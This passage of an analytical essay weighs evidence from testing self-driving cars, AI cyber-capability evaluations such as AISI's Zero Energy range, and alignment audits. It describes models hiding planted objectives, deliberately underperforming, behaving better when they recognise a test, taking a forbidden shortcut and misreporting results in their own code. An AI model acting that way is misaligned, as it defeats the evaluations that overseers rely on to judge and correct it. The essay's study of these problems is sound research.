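Someone with good prior evidence can be more confident, but most of that confidence comes from the prior evidence. Suppose a self-driving car has either a tenth of the human death rate or twice the human rate. Driving 100 million miles without a death is about eight times as likely in the first case. An observer who began 50% sure that the car was the safer kind ends up 89% sure, and one who began 90% sure ends up almost 99% sure. A researcher who had revisited Kalra and Paddock's problem recommended this kind of reasoning in *Autonomous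 Vehicle Safety* (2025), a message to a mailing list for safety engineers. Developers always take many precautions first, so the useful question is how much the miles add to the confidence those precautions justify.

The limit on what testing can show depends on how much faster a system can run in tests than in ordinary use. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system which receives one input a day, and which testers can check in a tenth of a second, would need only 1.3 years of testing to reach their target. Flight-control software already handles about ten inputs a second in ordinary use, so testing it at that rate saves no time. Testers of self-driving cars can get a similar speedup by skipping the uneventful miles.

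### How importance sampling lowers the price

Most miles of driving are uneventful and provide little information about crashes. Importance sampling makes dangerous situations more common in a test, then corrects the result for how rare they are in reality. If P(x) is the probability of situation x on the road and q(x) is its probability in the test, a crash in situation x counts as P(x)/q(x) of a crash. The estimated crash rate is the sum of these weighted crashes divided by the number of situations tested.

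Suppose another driver cuts in sharply on one trip in 10,000, and the car under test crashes in one of every 100 of these cases and never otherwise. Its crash rate is then one per million trips, so a tester who reproduces ordinary traffic needs about 100 million trips to see 100 crashes.

Now suppose the tester makes a driver cut in on half of all trips. The car crashes once in 200 trips, so 20,000 trips produce about 100 crashes. Each has a weight of (1/10,000)/(1/2), or 1/5,000, and the estimated rate is

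100 × (1/5,000) / 20,000 = 1 per million.

The answer is the same and about equally precise, for one five-thousandth as many trips.

The tester in this example knows in advance what is dangerous. In real traffic, danger depends on how several vehicles move over many seconds, and most combinations of movements are harmless. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) describes a method that concentrates tests around the most likely situations in each dangerous group. Earlier researchers had applied such methods to simple manoeuvres like a single lane change.

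Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained a neural network to find the dangerous moments in longer drives. The surrounding cars mostly behave like ordinary traffic, but at selected moments the network makes one of them more likely to do something hazardous, such as cutting in. Ordinary training fails at this task because crashes are so rare that the network gets almost no useful feedback. Feng and colleagues therefore removed the moments when no crash was near, more than 99% of the data in the highway simulations, and trained the network on the rest.

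They compared how many tests each approach needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%:

| Setting | Tests in ordinary traffic | Tests with trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 metres | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
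| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

On the two-lane highway, the trained traffic caused crashes about 20,000 times as often as ordinary traffic, but it sped up testing by a factor of only about 2,000. The crashes had unequal weights, so a few of them strongly affected the estimate, and the tester needed more crashes for the same precision.

Training the traffic is a fixed cost that a tester can spread over several driving systems. Feng and colleagues tested a second system with the same trained traffic, without adjusting it, and the testing was still about 1,000 times faster than ordinary testing.

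The evidence for the simulated speed-ups is strong because Feng and colleagues also ran 234 million tests in ordinary simulated traffic and got matching crash rates. Checking the larger figures in the same way would require 25 million tests on a track, which nobody could run.

### What the speed-up assumes about the simulator

Feng and colleagues call their method unbiased, meaning that on average it gives the same answer as their simulation of ordinary traffic. That answer can still be wrong if the simulation doesn't match real roads. In the cut-in example, if drivers cut in on three trips in 10,000 instead of the one that the simulation assumes, the true crash rate is three per million, but the estimate stays at one per million however many tests the tester runs.

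The test must also include every kind of situation in which the car could crash. Formally, q(x) has to be above zero wherever a crash is possible. If the car also hits people who step out from behind parked vans, but the simulator contains no pedestrians, the estimate leaves out those crashes. Feng and colleagues varied the road layout and the movement of other vehicles, but left conditions such as weather for later work. On the test tracks, the real car drove among virtual vehicles, so the results give little assurance that its sensors would detect real ones.

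Littlewood and Strigini (2011) made this point about software in general in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper. Cheaper computing had made very long simulated tests possible, but confidence then depended on the test equipment and the program that judged the results. An engineer who sees a 10% chance that a simulator leaves out an important danger can't get much beyond 90% confidence from simulation alone. Once a technique has made tests a thousand times cheaper, checking the simulator against real driving will usually add more assurance than running more tests.

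### What Waymo's miles support

A company can also collect the miles after release, by carrying passengers. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in five American metropolitan areas. It compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with what average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below follow from its published differences, and the ranges treat the human rate as exactly known:

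| Crashes involving | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| An airbag deploying in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

These reductions are far too large to be due to chance. They are much larger than the 20% improvement Kalra and Paddock used as their example, which is why a few hundred million miles are enough. The estimated reduction in serious crashes has been fairly stable, at 92% in Waymo's update at 170 million miles and 94% at 220 million, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026).

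The comparison depends partly on how complete the human records are. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. The figure for serious crashes is less certain because it is based on three events. Waymo counts a crash as serious only after obtaining a police report that classifies it as serious. If three more crashes qualified, the reduction would be 90%.

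An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which Waymo lists among its research partners, also found a large reduction in crashes, though a smaller one. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles.

Results for a single city or type of crash are weaker. Waymo had no serious crashes in Atlanta, which its charts show as a 100% reduction. But human drivers would have had only about two over the same 8.6 million miles, and a driver no better than average would have had none about 15% of the time. Waymo also had none in Los Angeles, where human drivers would have had about ten, and that is strong evidence that it is safer than they are. Injury crashes at intersections were 96% lower than for human drivers, but rear-end injury crashes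 were only 48% lower.

Waymo says it has too few miles to make a claim about deaths alone. Its total is almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but their figure applies only if nobody has died. Their figure also uses a national death rate that includes freeways, while Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets. Fewer serious crashes probably mean fewer deaths, but the mileage isn't enough to show how many fewer.

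Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its system avoided all of them when it took the place of the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it took the place of the other driver. These simulations are useful evidence about the mistakes people make, but they can't reveal a new kind of fatal crash that only a self-driving car would cause.

### What a software update does to earlier evidence

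Waymo's total combines every version of its software, so no single version has driven all 271 million miles. Waymo argues that splitting the data would leave too few crashes in each part, and researchers commonly pool data in the same way when they study other safety technology. The total is good evidence about the service's record so far, but weaker evidence about the current version.

Littlewood and Strigini explained in 1993 that a repair can invalidate earlier evidence of a system's reliability. It may introduce a new fault, and nothing limits how much worse that fault could be than the original. In their view, the system's behaviour could justify confidence in the repair only after the system had again run for a long time without a failure.

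Waymo drives about 4 million miles a week. If evidence from earlier versions didn't count, each new version would need to drive for about three and a half weeks without a serious crash to show that its serious-crash rate was below the human one. Showing the same for deaths would take more than a year without one.

Detecting that an update has made the car worse than the previous version takes longer, because the previous version already crashes rarely, and the time needed grows as the car gets safer. Waymo would have about an 80% chance of noticing within a month if an update doubled the rate of injury crashes, but it would need about four years to have the same chance if only the rate of serious crashes doubled. By then it would have replaced the software many times.

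Waymo therefore relies on a separate process to approve each version before release, including simulation and a written safety case, and uses the road data to check that process. This is a sensible use of the data, but it gives limited assurance about the next version. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if a method has succeeded n times out of n, an observer with no other evidence should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 20 good releases, that is about 95%. The formula assumes that the next release resembles the earlier ones, so the old evidence applies much more to a small software change than to a redesign or a move to a city with snow.

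## Dangerous-capability tests and how their result depends on the budget

A dangerous-capability test checks whether an AI model can do something dangerous, such as break into a company's network without help. If the model can't, its developer can argue that releasing it is safe even if someone gets past its safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a template for such "inability" arguments in 2024. But a model that has the capability can still fail the test because it ran out of time, lacked a tool or had too few attempts.

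### Elicitation

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can. Testers write good instructions, supply tools, and decide how many attempts the model gets and how many tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) it can use on each. They also switch off its safeguards, because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it.

The harness, or scaffold, can matter as much as the model. In its trends report, the UK AI Security Institute compared scaffolds on SWE-bench, a public set of programming problems. In late 2024, the best scaffolds built by outsiders raised the average success rate by almost 40% over that of the best model with a basic scaffold. New models with a basic scaffold did not overtake the previous generation's models with the best scaffold. The gap had narrowed by 2025, but the institute says its tests may still underestimate what models can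 do.

One success shows that a model has the capability, provided testers have confirmed that it didn't cheat, whereas a failure shows only that it didn't succeed with that budget. The check for cheating matters, since AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations.

The number of attempts also affects the result. Claude Mythos Preview first completed one of AISI's simulated attacks in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. At that rate, a tester who allowed only three attempts would have had about a one-in-three chance of seeing no success. Even ten failures out of ten would rule out only success rates above about 26%, at 95% confidence, and an attacker who can retry cheaply may need a much lower success rate than that.

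### How scores rise with the budget

Testers used to have little reason to pay for long attempts. Many models lost track of their work or couldn't recover from a mistake, so extra tokens raised the cost without raising the success rate. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports that this began to change with models released in November 2025. AISI and the security company Irregular each tested older and newer models on part of a private set of hacking tasks. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. The newer models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual.

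AISI found that the success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. In its illustration, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. On a logarithmic curve, that is about 5.4 points per doubling.

Fuzzing produced the same kind of curve, but stopping a capability test early can make a dangerous model look safe. If a safety policy sets the danger limit at a 20% success rate, this model is below it at 2 million tokens and crosses it at about 14 million, so the developer could get either result by choosing the budget.

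AISI's *More compute, more capability* later measured the effect on more kinds of task. The table combines its main results with those of the March study. A time horizon here is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time.

| What AISI measured | Smaller budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Effect of the larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow hacking tasks | 10 million | 50 million | About 8% of tasks solved for the first time |
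| Programming tasks | 1 million | 10 million | Performance about 25% higher |
| Maths and academic questions | 1 million | 5 million | Performance about 22% higher |
| Hacking time horizon, one recent model | 2.5 million | 50 million | From about 40 minutes to 4 hours |
| Hacking time horizon, leading models | 2.5 million | 50 million | From about 2 hours to 14 hours |

The 14-hour figure is less certain than the others, though the direction of the effect is clear. When AISI described its narrow hacking tasks earlier in 2026, the longest took a person 12 hours, so the estimate probably extends the fitted curve beyond the tasks. The budget also changes how fast models seem to improve. Over the previous year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

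Across 289 hacking and programming tasks, AISI found that models needed more tokens for tasks that would take a skilled person longer, even in the successful attempts that used the fewest tokens. Its rough guide is thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These figures are accurate to an order of magnitude at best. AISI also reports a power law with an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0. If tokens grew as that power of time, an hour-long task would need at most 60 times as many as a one-minute task, whereas the rough guide implies at least 100 times as many. On either estimate, a fixed token cap cuts off the longest tasks first, and serious attacks are usually long tasks.

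Larger budgets don't help on every test. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running code. It also cites results from METR, another evaluator, that suggest the gains may not continue at high budgets on every programming task.

Researchers also disagree about whether newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones. AISI found that they do. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports no consistent trend in the gain per token, but finds that the largest useful budget keeps growing. Either finding means that a budget large enough for last year's model may be too small for this year's.

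### Choosing a budget

At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, the average attempt cost only about $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. But testers need many tasks and several attempts at each. Eighty tasks with ten attempts each would cost about $8,000 per model at the average price.

Irregular proposes using the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. Suppose a tester makes 20 attempts with a limit of $20 each. Eight succeed at an average cost of $7.50 and twelve fail after using the full $20, so the total is $300, or about $38 per success. Raising the limit to $100 produces one more success, costing $60, but the eleven failures now cost $100 each. The total rises to $1,220, or about $136 per success.

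AISI suggests looking for the budget at which this figure is lowest. This is a good way to estimate what an efficient attacker would pay, but a poor stopping rule for a test meant to rule out a capability, because such a test also has to cover attackers who are willing to overpay. In the example, the higher limit cost more per success, but if the extra success came on a task the model had never solved before, a tester who stopped at the lower limit would have missed it.

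A better rule is to stop raising the budget when further increases no longer let the model solve harder tasks. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" in this way and to forecast results at large budgets from runs at smaller ones. Until such forecasts are reliable, a score that is still rising at the largest budget tested is a lower bound on what the model can do.

### A negative result that depended on the token limit

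Even a score that stays flat can mislead, as AISI's simulation The Last Ones shows. It is a cyber range, a practice network in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model that AISI tested completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens, but some did with 30 million or more.

An evaluator with a limit of 10 million tokens would therefore have reported that every model failed, including models that could finish the attack. More attempts under the same limit might not have helped, because AISI's finding about the successful attempts that used the fewest tokens suggests that the attack requires a minimum number of tokens. The evaluator also couldn't tell from the scores whether a model was close to succeeding, since a model that needs slightly more tokens scores zero, just like a model that could never succeed.

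Partial progress is more informative, because it shows whether a model gets further with a larger budget. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on this range and on a seven-step attack against an industrial control system. Performance rose with the logarithm of the budget, without a plateau. That curve was a good reason not to treat the early failures as a limit. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones.

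### Zero Energy

AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike the earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weak route planted for models to find. Its builders had modelled likely threats and followed many standard defensive practices. Reviewers who noticed a complete route into the network would presumably have closed it, so the review also served as a search for such routes.

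Three OpenAI models attempted it, with these results, announced in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) and reported in more detail by Constantin:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated technical fault. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes out of twelve imply a success rate of at least 78% under the same conditions, with 95% confidence.

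Those conditions favoured the models in several ways. AISI had disabled their cyber safeguards, so the results don't describe the public versions. Automated security controls were running, but no security team was watching for intruders or responding to them. A configuration error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no login details, but their position resembled that of an attacker who already has a foothold. The models had no internet access, and the network was smaller than most companies', with no cloud systems or real users. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that a smaller network has fewer ways in but is also easier to navigate.

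AISI describes the result as "a floor, not a ceiling". This is true of the models' skill once they are inside such a network, since better tools or more tokens could only raise a model's best performance. But the result isn't a floor for attacks from outside the network, because no model had to start there. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

The comparison between models also has a weakness. According to Thesis9, AISI cautioned that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. The NCSC titled its publication on the wider trend *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Zero Energy supports that description, because two newer models succeeded every time and an older one never did, but it doesn't show how large a budget the older model would have needed.

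### When a failed search goes out of date

Before the newer models attempted Zero Energy, a defender could have cited the experts' review of the design and GPT-5.6 Sol's failure to break in as evidence that the network was secure. Both were evidence that it could resist attackers of similar ability, but little evidence that it could resist attackers with GPT-6 Astra.

A failed search, like a failed red-team campaign, is more informative when the searcher is more capable. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a network contains a usable route. A failed search lowers that chance to 9% if the searcher would find such a route nine times in ten, but only to 47% if the searcher would find it one time in ten. Testers could roughly estimate a searcher's ability by hiding a difficult route in a copy of the network and checking whether the searcher finds it.

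Assurance based on a failed search can therefore disappear even if the system doesn't change. GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. If AISI had finished Zero Energy in July and tested only the model available then, its evidence that the network was secure would have lasted about four months at most. Language models similarly weakened the assurance from years of fuzzing when they found bugs it had missed in well-tested software. A formal proof remains valid when better search methods appear, as long as its assumptions hold.

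Claims about what a particular model can't do go out of date because people may build better scaffolds for it and falling prices make larger budgets affordable. This can happen to claims about GPT-5.6 Sol even though the model did not become more capable when its successors arrived. A developer that offers the model as a service can respond by testing it again and tightening the safeguards. If the developer has published the model's weights, it can't withdraw them, so the original test has to allow for years of better elicitation. A larger token budget can't correct a test in which the model recognised the evaluation and deliberately failed.

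A negative result also applies only to the targets tested. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model's capabilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". The same model later got through Zero Energy, a hardened network, in every completed run of AISI's test. The results don't contradict each other, because the targets differed and a configuration error by AISI made its test easier. But it would have been a serious mistake to treat Irregular's finding as a general limit on the model.

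If a model counts as safe until a test shows otherwise, the developer benefits from testing with a small budget. One response is to act on the possibility that a model is dangerous without waiting for proof. Under OpenAI's safety framework, one way for a model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity is to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal. While it was still evaluating Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level. A rule that treats such uncertainty as a reason to act makes the developer pay for better tests or stronger safeguards.

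### Saturated tests and the cost of replacing them

A capability test becomes saturated when nearly every new model passes it. Another pass confirms that the next model has the capability, as evaluators already expected, but can't show how much more dangerous it is than the last one. In Irregular's evaluation, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks, compared with 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, compared with 85%. Astra scored 52% on avoiding detection and Sol scored 51%, so only these tasks could still show whether a later model was better.

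Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded on nearly all of the longest of AISI's narrow hacking tasks, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that, according to AISI, success rates without the limit would be too high to calculate time horizons. Keeping the limit lets AISI compare models, but the score measures performance under a tight budget rather than the most a model can do.

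Evaluators can sometimes renew a test by replacing its contents. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 39% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. The model may have seen some of the older flaws in training, or the newer ones may be harder. Either way, evaluators can use the new version to distinguish between models again, and a 39% success rate on recent flaws is still concerning. People keep discovering vulnerabilities, so this kind of test is easier to renew than one that needs a new simulated company.

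In August 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench with 500 problems that people had checked. By February 2026, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI considered it no longer useful, because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the automatic checks that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Human checking had not prevented either fault, and high and low scores had become hard to interpret even before every model reached 100%.

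AISI's cyber ranges lasted for less time after publication:

| Range | Simulated target | First complete success |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Small, weakly defended company network | Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, about a month after AISI published results for earlier models |
| Cooling Tower | Industrial control system | A later version of Claude Mythos Preview, in 3 of 10 attempts |
| Zero Energy | Hardened company network with no planted route | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the first time AISI used the range |

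A range can still show improvement after a model first completes it. The later version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 for the earlier version. Zero Energy stopped being able to show improvement almost as soon as a model first succeeded, because both newer models succeeded in every completed run. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected Zero Energy "to hold for a lot longer".

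Most of the cost of such a test comes before the first run. Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure. If five people had worked on it throughout, at $15,000 a month each, their labour would have cost $375,000. At the median prices, the 23 successful runs cost about $7,000 in model usage, less than 2% of that labour cost. Evaluators would normally spread the fixed cost of building a test over many models, but they can't if the first strong models pass every time.

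Harder tests will also cost more to run. AISI spent an average of $10 on attempts capped at 50 million tokens, or at least $0.20 per million tokens. At that rate, a week-long task that needs a billion tokens would cost at least $200 per attempt, and ten attempts at each of fifty such tasks would cost at least $100,000 per model. A large developer can afford this, but it is a considerable expense for a small outside evaluator.

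Changing an existing range may be cheaper than building another. AISI could make Zero Energy harder and more realistic by adding active defenders or by starting the model outside the network. Even without these changes, AISI can still use the range to compare models by speed and cost. The attack cost about 40% as much with GPT-6.2 Astra as with GPT-6 Astra, which helps in estimating how many attackers could afford such an attack.

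Whether a harder test is worth its cost depends on what decision it could change. OpenAI has already placed GPT-6.2 Astra in the highest category of its framework, so a harder range could not raise the rating. Defenders could still use one to learn which protections work against such a model. A developer deciding whether to release the model can no longer argue that it lacks the dangerous capability, so evidence about its safeguards is now more useful.

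## Audits of models and companies, by hours and by access

Auditors may see only a model's answers, or also its training data, its internal activity and the company's records. An audit's funder can pay for more hours or deeper access. The best evidence about whether time or access adds more comes from experiments in which researchers plant a problem in a model and ask others to find it, because the researchers know the right answer.

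### Games with a planted objective

In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its training scored answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what to look for, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found the hidden objective. Three successes out of four are compatible with a true success rate from 19% to 99%. *AuditBench* also cites a game run by Taylor and colleagues, in which some models deliberately underperformed on capability tests. Auditors who could only send prompts and read the answers had too little access to identify those models.

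Games with human auditors can't show how success grows with hours. A team that has learned the answer can't repeat the game, auditors differ in skill, and few people are expert enough to take part. Researchers have therefore turned to AI agents, which can restart the same investigation from scratch any number of times.

### Repeating an investigation

*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes three agents that Anthropic built to audit models. One of them, the investigator, can chat with the target model, search its training data and use interpretability tools to study its internal activity. On the game devised by Marks and colleagues, a single investigation succeeded 13% of the time. The investigator tended to fixate on an early idea, and the agents sometimes lost track of their work during long investigations. The success rate rose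 to 42% when Bricken and colleagues ran many investigations in parallel and had another agent combine the findings.

If single investigations succeed 13% of the time, at least one of k independent investigations succeeds with probability 1 − 0.87ᵏ, which is 24% for two, 43% for four, 67% for eight and 89% for sixteen. The second investigation adds 11 percentage points and the sixteenth adds less than two, so repetition has diminishing returns, as in fuzzing. The pooled result of 42% is about what four investigations would achieve if someone could always pick out the right answer. A pool of more than four would have contained the right answer more often than that, so the combining step must have lost some successes.

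Extra effort therefore seems more useful when spent on new attempts than on extending one investigation. The same was true of the automated attackers that Bhatt and colleagues ran. But Bricken and colleagues also found that the interpretability tools and the search of training data were key to the agent's success, and an outsider with only a chat window has neither. They had used the same game while developing the agent, so its success rate on an unfamiliar problem may be lower.

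Another of the three agents holds hundreds of conversations with a model to look for any worrying behaviour. It found seven of ten planted behaviours by producing many suspicious transcripts, which a person then had to read. Cheap machine hours can create a need for expensive human hours, as happened when language models searched Firefox for bugs.

### Tools that help and tools that mislead

AuditBench is a larger set of such games. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests, in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. For each behaviour, they trained some versions on documents that described it and others on conversations that showed it. They then trained each version not to confess, using one of two methods, one more effective than the other. This produced 56 target models.

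The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It wrote up to 25,000 tokens per investigation and then made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, of which one had to be right. Sheshadri and colleagues compared ordinary chat with twelve added tools, and ran 16 investigations of each model with each setup, almost 12,000 in all. Some of the results were:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access it needs | Success rate |
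|---|---|---|
| None | Chat | 35.5% |
| Text completion: the model continues raw text, outside any chat | Raw text input | 35% |
| Text completion, with a helper model writing many varied prompts | Raw text input | 58.0% |
| Prefilling: the auditor writes the start of the model's reply | Control of the reply | 35% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | Control of the reply | 51.6% |
| Findings from an earlier automated audit | Chat | 30.9% |
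| Honesty steering: altering internal activity to make the model more honest | Model internals | 22.3% |

Tools that needed slightly more access than a chat window, but no view of the model's internals, outperformed those with the deepest access. Text completion and prefilling didn't help until a helper model used them well, which improved results by about 20 percentage points.

Sheshadri and colleagues give three reasons why a tool that turns up good evidence may not help an investigating agent. First, the agent may not use it enough. In two thirds of the investigations that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. Second, the tool can distract the agent. Models under honesty steering often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted effort on these false leads. Agents that read the earlier audit's findings questioned the target about a third as often as agents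 without them. Third, the agent may fail to work out what the evidence means. In one model that cheated on programming tasks, an interpretability tool picked up signs of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating.

One case shows how many repeated investigations a better tool can replace. A model was trained to be sceptical of proposals to regulate AI. With chat alone, the agent identified this in 1 of 16 investigations. An interpretability tool raised the count to 8, and prefilling with a helper model raised it to 15. At a success rate of 1 in 16, the agent would need about 43 investigations with chat alone to match the chance of success of a single investigation with prefilling. If its true success rate with chat alone were 30%, the top of the 95% range, it would still need eight.

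Better tools hardly helped on the hardest models, which had learned their behaviour from conversations and had the more effective training against confession. No tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the twelve lowered it. The average success rate across setups was 22%. Investigating each model three times could raise that to at most 53%, and to less if some models are much harder than others. Spending on repeated investigations may therefore work better than spending on tools for these models, but three investigations also produce up to thirty guesses, and in a real audit nobody knows which guess is right.

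These results may not carry over to real problems. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behaviours can leave traces that make them easier to find than problems that arise naturally in training. They also fixed the length of each investigation, so AuditBench measures the value of tools but not how success changes with the hours spent.

Audits by people working with agents have had good results on easier targets. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a human auditor and an auditing agent examined five models, three of them trained to sabotage Anthropic without hiding it. The pair identified all three and did not flag the two harmless models. Because the test included only three saboteurs, the true detection rate could be as low as 37%, at 95% confidence. The result is encouraging for detecting crude sabotage, but a model that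 concealed its aims would be much harder to catch.

### When the model recognises the test

An audit of behaviour is informative only if the model behaves in the audit as it does elsewhere. Kaur warned of deliberate underperformance, and O’Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, also describes models that recognise a test and present themselves as safer and more cooperative than they are. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

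A simple model shows what this does to the value of a test. Suppose a model recognises a share r of its tests, behaves perfectly in those and behaves normally in the rest. Then n tests without a failure are worth only (1 − r)n ordinary ones, and the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate of

3 / ((1 − r)n).

To show that the failure rate is below 1%, a tester needs 300 tests without a failure if the model recognises none of them as tests, 3,000 if it recognises 90% and 30,000 if it recognises 99%. If the model recognises every test of a certain kind, running more tests of that kind doesn't help. The tester also has to know what share of the tests the model recognises, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

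To find cases where a model recognizes a test without saying so, Anthropic has an investigator with interpretability tools review transcripts of its automated audits. Awareness of being tested shaped a real choice in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) takes these figures from Anthropic's report on the model and objects that Anthropic reports little about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The objection is fair, because a reader can't correct the audit's results for the effect without knowing its direction and size.

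peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured the effect in one case. The task tempted the model to take a forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line lowered the rate of the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. A tester who wants a 95% chance of seeing Fable 5.2 take the shortcut at least once needs eight runs without the line and 42 with it, so the warning makes each run worth about a fifth as much.

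This was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it tentative. It also showed another difficulty in testing capable models. Fable 5.2 seemed so honest that peralice at first suspected the automatic grader's flags were false alarms. A closer look showed that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code.

OpenAI found the opposite effect. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six made the right decision less often in safety tests than in comparable real use. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose for the test. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose or a false one changed its score substantially, in opposite directions.

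The two findings are compatible. The line peralice added stated that the benchmark measured behaviour, which revealed part of its purpose. In both experiments, the model may have been responding to what it inferred the tester wanted. If so, a test result could be too good or too bad depending on that inference, and repeating the test would make the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

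### The price of more realistic tests

One remedy is to make tests hard to distinguish from real use. In June 2026, OpenAI announced deployment simulation, which tests a new model before release by having it answer a sample of past conversations with OpenAI's released models. TechNews' *OpenAI「部署模擬」以真實對話模擬實際上線環境，提前找出 AI 風險* (2026) explains that the new model is less likely to notice a test when the conversation looks natural. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), published in December, lists the method alongside monitoring during training and staff use, and says its fixed sets of test questions are limited because models can recognize them as tests.

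Testing a model on old conversations costs little for a company that has already stored them. But these conversations are a sample of ordinary use, so finding no failures in them is weak evidence that rare failures don't occur. Simulating an agent's work costs more because the tester also has to supply the websites, files and programs the agent would encounter.

The other remedies also depend on inside information. Anthropic's transcript reviews require access to the model's internal activity, and Hsu and Arnesen needed usage records to find the gap between tests and real use. OpenAI has started tracking that gap directly. An outside auditor can't do any of this without the company's cooperation. Independent researchers also have to pay for their own runs, which are expensive enough that peralice tried only one change to the instructions.

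Models' ability to recognize tests is therefore a strong argument for paying for more access before paying for more hours. Once a model starts to treat an auditor's questions as a test, more questions of the same kind add little. Records of what the model did when nobody was auditing it avoid much of the problem, and the auditor can search them as often as needed.

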